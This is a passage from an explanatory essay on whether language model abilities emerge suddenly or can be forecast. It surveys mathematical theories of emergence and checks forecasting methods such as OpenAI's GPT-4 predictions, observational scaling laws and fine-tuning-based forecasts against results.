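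Bender's claim about meaning is harder to test. The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, so a network that predicts moves well has all the information it needs to reconstruct the board. Text is a much less complete record of the world. Success with Othello shows that predicting sequences can produce a model of what they describe, but it doesn't show how good a model of the world a network can learn from text.

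*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* takes a middle position, arguing that language models extrapolate from patterns in their training data in a direction set by the prompt. This fits most of the experiments here, including those showing the limited reach of reinforcement learning. But this account sets no limit on how far extrapolation can go, so it is difficult to say which future result would refute it.

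Some leading researchers accept that scaling has worked but doubt that it will be enough. Yann LeCun said before he left Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He favours systems that learn by acting as well as by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next, instead of every word or pixel. People who share his view often point to how little experience humans need. A reporter for Transformer got a driving licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. The 50 hours exclude the years a learner driver has already spent learning how objects and people move. The gap is still very large, and nothing in the experiments on data or architecture comes close to closing it.

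Those experiments don't establish that language models will stop improving, either, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. LeCun's argument would be much stronger if one of his designs learned a skill from far less data than the Transformer architecture needs, or had a steeper loss curve, as that architecture had compared with the LSTM. Comparing the designs at several scales on the same data would be a fair test.

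Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Gundlach's results suggest why big computers would still be necessary, since a small experiment would not have shown most of the Transformer's advantage.

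## Mathematical accounts of why skills might appear suddenly

A language model's average loss falls smoothly with scale, yet small networks have acquired induction heads and parity rules abruptly. Several groups have proposed mathematical explanations of how both can happen, but they disagree about what determines when a skill appears, and so about what a forecaster would have to measure.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

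Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces. They call these quanta, after the physicist Max Planck's chunks of energy. A quantum might be a single fact or a simple procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. Their theory has three assumptions:

- A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
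- Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a network at a larger scale gets further down the same list.
- The share of text that each quantum helps to predict follows a power law.

Under the last assumption, the quantum at place r on the list helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/r^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Suppose that a network has learned the first n quanta. Its loss is a on text that needs one of them and b on text that needs any other. The average loss is then a, plus (b − a) times the share of text that needs a missing quantum. Adding up the shares from place n + 1 onwards gives a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so

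L ≈ a + c/n^α

where c is a constant. This is the same shape as the scaling law for parameters, with a in the place of the floor E. To get from quanta to parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum.

Suppose, for example, that α is 1 and the network needs 100 examples. The most common quantum then helps with 61% of the text, the next with 15% and the one after that with 7%.

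| Quanta learned | Text that needs a missing quantum | Training examples required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 16,000 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 66,000 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 263,000 |
| 80 | 0.76% | 1,050,000 |

The share in the middle column halves with every fourfold increase in data, which is a smooth power law. But when the network learns its 41st quantum, it goes from failing to succeeding at one skill, while the share falls only from 1.50% to 1.46%, a change too small to notice in the average loss.

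The theory also allows for gradual improvement on benchmarks. A benchmark score jumps if it depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together on the list, and rises steadily if it depends on quanta spread along the list.

#### Parity problems and ordinary text

Michaud and colleagues tested whether the mechanism can work by combining 500 parity problems into one dataset, with frequencies that followed a power law. Small networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly. Loss fell faster with training time than the theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 rather than about 0.29, because the rarer problems took less extra time to learn than expected. Michaud and colleagues had built the dataset to satisfy their main assumptions, so the result shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't show that it operates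 in language models.

Ordinary text fits the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.4 billion parameters outside its vocabulary layers. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, as the theory predicts when a token depends on one quantum. On most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that several quanta contribute to these tokens, but a gradual process without any quanta would look the same. They say the discreteness of quanta is probably their riskiest assumption. They had only one training run per size, so the random seed may have caused some of the sharp drops.

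The researchers then looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory implied that group size should fall as a power law in rank, with an exponent of 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. On the parity data, where they knew the true exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

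With an error of that size, the measurement is compatible with the theory but also with very different ones. Halving the avoidable loss takes over 4,000 times as many quanta if the exponent is 1.08, but only 18 times as many if it is 1.24.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a less strict order of learning, in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. In one limiting case, the loss follows the same exponents as in the quantization model, so we can't infer from a smooth loss curve whether networks learn skills one at a time.

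Michaud and colleagues' quantization model explains how thousands of sudden changes could add up to a smooth curve. It doesn't explain why a network would learn a single skill suddenly, since they assume from the start that a network either has a skill or doesn't. Barak and colleagues come closer to explaining this in their work on parity, where the relevant weights grow faster the larger they are.

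### What a lower loss guarantees

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take the scaling law as given and calculate what a low loss guarantees about skills. They avoid deciding what a skill is or how a network learns one.

They divide text into short pieces and link each piece to the k skills a reader needs to understand it. One of their examples is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", follow the word "because" and know something about councils and protests. They assume that each piece's k skills are a random draw from a long list.

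If a network gives the councilmen and the demonstrators a probability of one half each, its loss is 0.69. People are certain of the answer, so all of this loss is avoidable. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that a network's loss on such comprehension questions closely follows the avoidable part of its ordinary loss. The whole theory depends on this assumption, which is difficult to check because measuring the avoidable part requires knowing the floor E.

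#### Why errors can't all fall on the same skills

Suppose that a network makes mistakes on a share θ of the pieces. The worry is that these mistakes might be concentrated on a large group of skills, leaving the network incompetent at all of them. Let f be the share of skills in this group. If mistakes had nothing to do with skills, a share f of the links from the mistaken pieces would lead to the group. Let x be the larger share that does so when mistakes are concentrated. Arora and Goyal's result, slightly rearranged, is that such a concentration is practically impossible when

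H(θ) < kθ × D(x‖f)

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) measures how many different sets of pieces the mistakes could form, and D(x‖f) = x log(x/f) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − f)) measures how unlikely random links are to lead to the group so often. When the right-hand side is larger, each set is so unlikely to be suitable that none should be, despite the enormous number of possible sets.

It follows that at least 1 − f of the skills have an error rate of no more than xθ/f. With f at 20%, the formula gives these guarantees:

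| Skills needed per piece | Pieces with a mistake | Highest error rate on at least 80% of skills |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 31% |
| 8 | 5% | 16% |
| 16 | 10% | 24% |

Halving the mistakes roughly halves the guaranteed maximum error rate. Text that needs more skills per piece gives a stronger guarantee, because each mistake is spread over more skills. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text if the loss falls equally fast on both. They knew of no study that had tested this.

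The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. If the avoidable loss halves, a network makes about as many mistakes on pairs of pieces as it previously made on single pieces. A pair of pieces needs twice as many skills, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs of skills. Under the original Chinchilla formula, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves this loss. Each such increase should therefore double the number of skills that a network can combine with the same competence.

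Three such increases would take a network from single skills to combinations of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² such combinations, far more than any training set could contain, so the network must handle most of them without having seen them. The theory therefore describes an ability that is neither designed nor present in the data.

But the theory doesn't predict sudden jumps, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". The guarantee holds only once mistakes are rare enough, but the underlying ability could have been improving before then. It also holds only for text similar to the training data, and only if skills mix at random. If two skills nearly always occur together, mistakes can concentrate on both more easily than the formula allows.

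#### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur, Arora, Goyal and others tested the prediction about combinations on the chatbots of the time. They collected 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They then asked each chatbot to illustrate k random skills in a short text on a random topic, using at most k − 1 sentences. The task is hard for people too, and the researchers took over seven minutes on average when the text had to include four skills.

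GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The table shows how often each chatbot got full marks under the strictest rules, which excluded the most common skills and gave no credit for any skill the text mentioned by name. Each chatbot had three attempts at every combination, and only the best counted.

| Chatbot | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
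|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 3% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 6% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 22% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The larger LLaMA-2 models did better, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less consistent across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 under more lenient rules. The results don't test the predicted doubling for every tenfold increase in scale, because that would require a family of models whose training data grew along with their parameters, and the LLaMA-2 models all had the same training data.

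Yu and colleagues also estimated whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers. They raised the frequency of a typical skill (at most 1.44%) to the power of k, the number of skills combined, then multiplied by the frequency of a typical topic (0.22%) and by the number of sentences in a large open collection of training text (50 billion). This gives the expected number of existing passages for each combination, about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so at least some of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes must have been new.

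The estimate for six skills is more convincing than the one for five. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. If it were ten times as large as the open collection, the expected number of passages for five skills would rise to 0.7, enough to account for every success, but the number for six skills would still be only 0.01. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded its own work and showed signs of a small bias towards its own family of models.

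### Tasks that need several skills at once

Under the more lenient rules, the share of GPT-4's answers that earned full marks fell from 94% with two skills to 29% with six, while the average share of skills it illustrated correctly fell only from 96% to 84%. Multiplication accounts for most of this difference. If GPT-4 illustrated each of six skills correctly 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right about 35% of the time.

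Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, use the same multiplication to explain when a network learns a combined task. They assume that the task needs n elementary abilities. At each training step the network has a probability p of acquiring any ability it still lacks. It acquires them independently and never forgets them. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

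P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

and solving for t gives the time needed to reach any chosen probability:

t = log(1 − P^(1/n)) / log(1 − p)

With p at 1%, the formula gives the following times:

| Abilities needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| 4 | 83 | 183 | 364 |
| 16 | 200 | 315 | 501 |

A network becomes able to do a combined task only slightly later than its parts, because the delay grows with the logarithm of n, the number of abilities the task requires. Raising n from 4 to 16 adds 132 steps to the time needed for a 50% chance of being able to do the task. Once a network has many elementary abilities, the number of tasks it can do by combining them could therefore grow very quickly.

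Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger n as much sharper, which is true on a chart that gives each tenfold increase in training the same width. But counted in steps, the rise from 10% to 90% takes longer with 16 abilities (301 steps) than with one (219). The formula therefore explains a long wait before the rise better than it explains a fast rise.

#### The small blue triangle

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. They trained the networks on four of the eight combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small), then prompted them to generate the other four.

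The network first learned to draw new combinations that differed from some training image in only one property. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could draw those that were blue, a colour that was rare in the training images. The small blue triangle differed from every training image in at least two properties, and the network suddenly became able to draw it around the 40th pass. The researchers measured success by multiplying the probabilities that the shape, size and colour were right. When they averaged the three probabilities instead, progress looked smooth.

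This resembles the p^L argument about all-or-nothing scoring, but an average would be misleading here because a small red triangle is not what the user asked for. The details also fit a simpler explanation than many abilities multiplying together. The network had learned shape and size well before colour, so most of the jump came from learning colour.

The assumption that abilities are independent failed in another experiment. When trained on a different set of four combinations, in which each property still varied, the network drew small triangles when prompted for small circles. Further training on an added combination didn't fix this. A network can therefore be trained on every component of a task and still not learn to separate them.

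The main pattern held only partly in photographs of faces, where the researchers varied gender, smiling and hair colour. The network again tended to learn combinations closer to the training data first, but it learned one unseen combination before some it had trained on.

### A threshold in the data itself

Some of the same researchers later looked at how the training data fits together to find the cause of jumps. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) first proposes a stricter definition, under which an ability is emergent if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the network learning general structure in the data that those tasks need.

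Researchers invented a small language to study why skills might appear suddenly. It has a grammar and rules about which words belong together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language contains 900 nouns and 18,000 properties in ten classes. The researchers trained a Transformer on newly generated sentences at every step, which rules out grokking. The model had to write sentences freely, put scrambled sentences in order, and build sentences from given words.

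| Training steps | Structure the network learned | What happened to the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar | It began to put individual words in the right place |
| About 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects belong together | Accuracy on both narrower tasks rose suddenly soon afterwards |
| After about 10,000 | Which descriptions suit which nouns | Both tasks began to improve steadily on sentences with descriptions |

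The loss and the error on partial-credit scores dropped at the same points, so the jumps don't depend on pass-or-fail scoring. The narrower tasks improved just after the network had learned the structure they needed, which is good evidence that the missing structure had been holding them back.

#### Joining up the pairs

Lubana and colleagues explain the last stage mathematically. The network had to judge pairs of nouns and properties it had never seen together. If it has read about a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks, it can infer that a lawyer may also be stoic, because the lawyer and the man share a property. Nothing connects the lawyer to a telephone that rings, so the network has no basis for inferring that a lawyer may ring.

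We can draw this as a network of points, with a line between a noun and a property whenever the training text has paired them. With few lines, the points form many small islands, and the Transformer can infer very little. As lines are added at random, the islands join, and beyond a certain number a single cluster connects a large share of the points. Physicists call this percolation. For E nouns and K properties, the threshold is at about

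√(E × K) pairs

A class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, and the formula gives a threshold of only about 400. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the threshold. The largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing after the threshold, so the theory predicts a bend in the curve, not a vertical jump. The network's accuracy on descriptions followed that pattern. It stayed around 10% to 15% and then climbed to 30% or 35%, above the 20% that memorised pairs alone could have produced at best.

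Lubana and colleagues tested the theory by changing the number of descriptive properties. With more properties, the bend came later, but the network learned the rules for verbs at the same time as before. They report that the formula predicts how far the bend moves.

This account doesn't by itself predict when the bend occurs. The training text could contain about 15% of the pairs in a class, or 24,000, which is some 60 times the threshold. The points must therefore have been connected well before the text ran out of new pairs. Presumably the network had to train on each pair many times before it could use the connection, and a forecaster would need to know how many. This is still the most persuasive of these accounts, because the threshold follows from the structure of the data and the researchers changed that structure to test whether the timing changed.

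### A theory of infinitely large models

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious theory. It expresses a model's performance as a function of its data, size and training steps, and lets all three grow to infinity. In this theory, emergent intelligence can exist only if performance converges to a limit as they grow. Emergent abilities are the behaviour of the infinite system, and scaling laws describe how fast finite models approach it.

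Most of the mathematics concerns the stack of similar blocks that makes up a Transformer. Shu and colleagues measure the maximum factor by which a block can stretch the difference between two inputs. If every block stretched differences by 10%, a hundred blocks would multiply a difference by almost 14,000. They prove that an infinite stack converges only if, beyond some depth, no block stretches differences and the blocks become more and more alike. They conclude from this test that designs like GPT-2, but not those like GPT-1, have emergent intelligence.

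The conditions may help decide which architectures can safely be made deeper, but their link to emergence comes from the definition. A table of word sequences like Google's 2007 translation model would also approach a limit as its data grew, and few people would call it intelligent. The existence of a limit also doesn't determine whether performance approaches it smoothly or in steps.

Shu and colleagues report experiments that support their theory, including evidence that the blocks of open models become more alike in the way it requires. This is evidence about the stability of those models. To test the claim about emergence, they would have to predict the scale at which a skill appears, or show that a design that fails their conditions can't acquire it.

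### What a forecaster would need to know

The other four theories all give a reason why skills appear when they do, but each requires information that is hard to get for a real language model.

| Theory | What the timing depends on | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | How often the skill helps to predict the text | That frequency, and the number of examples the network needs |
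| Arora and Goyal | The avoidable loss | The floor E, and how many skills a piece of text needs |
| Okawa and colleagues | When the network acquires the component skills | A full list of components, and how fast the network learns each |
| Lubana and colleagues | How densely the data connects related things | The structure behind the data, and how often the network must see each connection |

Arora and Goyal's account is the least useful for predicting a particular skill, because its guarantee covers most skills without identifying which ones. A developer could use it to predict that the next model will combine more skills, but not that the model will be able to do a certain task.

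Michaud and colleagues' theory looks the easiest to apply because researchers can count the examples in a training set. Briakou and colleagues counted the translations in PaLM's data. But removing those translations did little harm to the larger of their two test models on well-resourced languages, so direct examples are only part of what helps. The number of examples a network needs also varies. Okawa's diffusion models learned to change colour after about ten images of a large blue circle, but needed more to learn to change shape.

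A forecaster who uses the multiplicative theory must identify every skill a task requires, since one overlooked skill could delay a model's success at the whole task. As Boaz Barak argued about tasks with many steps, identifying them all is often impossible, especially before anyone has solved the task.

Lubana and colleagues suggest a way to predict jumps in skill without a complete theory of language. If several tasks jump together in one training run, researchers can look for a structure the tasks share and design a test for it. In the next run, progress on that test should show when the tasks are about to improve. The formula for the timing of induction heads shows how precise such predictions can be once researchers know which structure to look for. But the method needs one run where the jump has already happened, so it is better suited to predicting when a second model will gain a skill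 than when the skill will first appear in a frontier model.

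## Forecasts of capability checked against results

The most direct way to test whether capability is predictable is to forecast a stronger model's performance from the results of weaker models, then compare the forecast with what the stronger model does. Several groups have tried this since 2023. A correct forecast means more if the stronger model used far more compute than the weaker ones, and if the researchers recorded it before anyone knew the result. In some of the tests below, they did so. In others, they held out the results of stronger models that already existed, which is a less demanding test because they could keep adjusting the method until it worked.

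### GPT-4's loss and coding ability

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts while it was training GPT-4. A training run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the engineers wanted to know in advance where it would end up. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, they fitted this curve to the final losses of models trained in the same way with 10,000 times less compute:

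L(C) = aC^b + c

C is compute, b is negative, and c is the floor, like E in the earlier scaling law. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast on the published chart. The report doesn't give a figure for the error.

OpenAI also forecast a skill. HumanEval is a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short program in the language Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The engineers found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems falls roughly as a power of compute:

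average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

This formula makes a steep rise in the pass rate easier to forecast. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side:

| Compute (invented) | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

Anyone who knew the exact pass rates of the first two models could draw the curve and forecast those of the other three, even though the first two would look like failures on an ordinary test.

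The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts based on models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

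Forecasting a skill across a thousandfold gap in compute is impressive. But the 15 excluded problems are the most relevant to the debate about emergence, because smaller models solved them too rarely for anyone to measure a pass rate. The report also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, rather than the ordinary average people usually quote. The hardest problems affect the logarithmic average much more. If a model passes three problems 90%, 50% and 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 47%, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that passes each one about 17% of the time. GPT-4's published HumanEval score was 67%, and the report doesn't forecast that figure.

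OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the forecasting exercise. OpenAI planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs. Pachocki expected new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but named no task or score, so this isn't the same kind of forecast.

### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues attempted a similar forecast and published the details in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They asked a model the same question repeatedly until it had given a fixed number of correct answers, usually one or two. They estimated the success rate by dividing that number by the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt has an estimated success rate of 0.005%, which a test with one attempt per question would almost certainly record as zero.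 The researchers stopped at 100,000 attempts.

Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. Their formula has the same form as OpenAI's but uses parameters in place of compute. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average over all questions. They made another by fitting a curve to each question and averaging the results, because a model can master the easy questions while barely improving on the hard ones. When a question was too hard to produce enough successes, they used the model's loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

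| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 9.3% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 21% too high | 2.9% too high |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 9.0% too high | 1.7% too high |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.26% | 8.7% too low | 19% too high |

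The errors are percentages of the actual rate. The paper's abstract gives only the smallest of the eight, 0.05%. The others are still small for success rates this low, and other researchers had cited the emoji task as an emergent ability. However, the forecasts extrapolated only a short way in scale. The 2.4-billion-parameter model is only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to make the forecasts, and it used about 2.6 times the compute because the researchers increased the data in proportion to size.

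The researchers tested eight tasks in which a model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows, and the researchers could fit a curve only after seeing the results. They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain this if each step follows the formula. Such a chain improves quickly at first because of its easy steps, then slows because of its hardest one, so a forecast from small models would be too high, if anything.

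Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a large model may have two internal mechanisms for the same task. Small models would succeed mainly through one, and the other, which improves faster with size, would take over in larger models. Results from small models would then not predict the faster improvement. The researchers call their test of this idea superficial because it showed only that a curve with two mechanisms fits the results.

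### Using public models as the evidence

Few researchers can afford to train a whole family of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. The researchers looked for the combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, which is close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%. The second mainly reflects reasoning and the third programming.

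They forecast a model's score on a new task from these three measures:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is a weighted sum of the three measures plus a constant, and the researchers fit the weights and the constant to weaker models. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. As x rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Steady general progress can therefore produce a steep rise on a particular task.

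For most tasks, the researchers fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest LLaMA-2 model, and tested it on the 30 trained with more. One of these, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, was trained with 75 times the cutoff. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curve predicted the rise in scores on these tasks well, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Its forecasts were also much more accurate than those based on compute, which is hard to compare between model families.

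The researchers could have adjusted their method to suit existing models, so they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 to test them on later ones. By September other developers had released 20 more models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the forecasts held up on those too, which is the best test of the method. The researchers also used the scores of weaker models to forecast how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, but they held out only the top tenth of models on each of two agent tests.

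Ruan and colleagues calculate x for a new model from that model's own benchmark scores. So they can predict that a model with certain scores on MMLU and HumanEval will probably be able to unscramble words, but not when such a model will exist. To predict that, a developer must first forecast the benchmark scores. This is possible within a single model family, because the three measures rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but any error in the forecast scores would carry over into the forecast of the ability.

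### Fine-tuning weak models to reveal a coming rise

OpenAI's method and Hu's both need small models that sometimes succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case in which every available model is still at chance. The researchers fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of one task. Like those of ordinary models, the fine-tuned models' scores stay flat and then rise as the pretraining loss falls, but the rise begins at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models. The rise began earlier when the researchers used more examples.

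They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, found the pretraining loss T at which scores began to rise, and fitted

T(D) = k × (log D)^m + c

where k, m and c are constants. They then extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose that scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.3 with 5,000 examples, 2.2 with 500 and 2.1 with 50. If m is 1, the rise should begin at 2.0 with the five examples in a prompt. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

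The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They made forecasts from copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The forecasts for all four tests were within 0.1 of the actual threshold. The researchers then repeated the exercise without the later copies to find out how early they could have made each forecast.

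| Test | How much less compute the forecast needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Another forecast by Snell and colleagues shows that a margin of 0.1 in loss is less strict than it looks. LLaMA-2 could solve almost none of the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and its 70-billion-parameter version scored only 0.16%. They estimated that scores would begin to rise at a loss about 0.15 lower, which a larger LLaMA-2 would reach at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Meta never released such a model, so the forecast remains untested. But if a difference of 0.15 separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 could mean a factor of two or three in model size. Many of the errors on the four tests were much smaller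 than 0.1, however.

The forecasts predict when scores will begin to rise, but not how quickly or how far. They require examples of the task, so they can't be made for an ability that nobody has thought of. All the copies used for the main forecasts came from a single training run, and another random seed might have given a somewhat different threshold. Snell's group doesn't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, but it may speed up a change inside the model or draw out an ability that is already there. The group expects the method to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as agent tasks.

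Even so, this is the only one of these methods designed for models that show no sign of the ability. But it only predicts results at two to four times the compute, compared with a thousand times for OpenAI's coding forecast.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many standard benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Counting rare successes doesn't help with these, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of a score step by step to find where it becomes unpredictable.

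The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer, out of everything it might write. Researchers then divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share. Finally, they mark the question correct if no other option has a larger share. In this invented example, two models answer the same question:

| Model (invented) | Right answer | Most likely wrong answer | Other two wrong answers together | Right answer's share | Result |
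|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1% | 2% | 40% | Correct |
| Larger | 10% | 12% | 2% | 42% | Wrong |

The larger model is five times as likely to write the right answer, and the right answer's share has gone up slightly. It still gets the question wrong because it is even more likely to write one particular wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That fell to about 40% of questions when they used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the answer choices, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

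The Stanford group's 2023 paper used the Brier score to make jumps in performance disappear, but the score didn't solve the forecasting problem. Although it gives partial credit, it still depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. Researchers therefore can't always forecast a metric that changes smoothly.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close to exceeding the right answer's probability. A forecaster would need a separate curve for each option on each question, or over 56,000 curves for MMLU. Such curves may exist, since the probabilities of wrong answers tend to rise with compute along with those of right ones. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the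 study did not try to extend the curves to larger models.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Researchers who develop a forecasting method also choose the tasks they test it on. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, wanted to know how common predictable tasks are. They went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a simple curve:

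y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The 39% figure describes this set of models and tests, not the share of all abilities that are predictable. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with a second study that shared ten tasks with the first, and three of the ten behaved quite differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which gave models more options to choose from. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also follow a curve over a wider range of losses.

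The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. Lourie's group used a conversational question-answering test to compare models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the group measured loss on C4, but at a lower loss when it measured loss on computer code. A developer choosing between the two collections could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same models, depending on the text used to measure the loss.

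#### Scores that fall before they rise

The most awkward tasks to forecast are those on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected examples. In one, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Taking a bet with a 5% chance of winning $10 and a 95% chance of losing $50 is a bad decision even if the player wins. But in the prompt's worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, so a model can learn to judge by the outcome alone.

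OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI cites this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Other researchers have found the same U-shaped pattern on other tasks. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models are good enough to pick up the misleading shortcut, while the largest can work out the intended task.

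### What small experiments can and can't support

Even forecasts of loss, the most predictable quantity, can go wrong when they start from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* that much of the problem is poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as how large the adjustments to the parameters should be.

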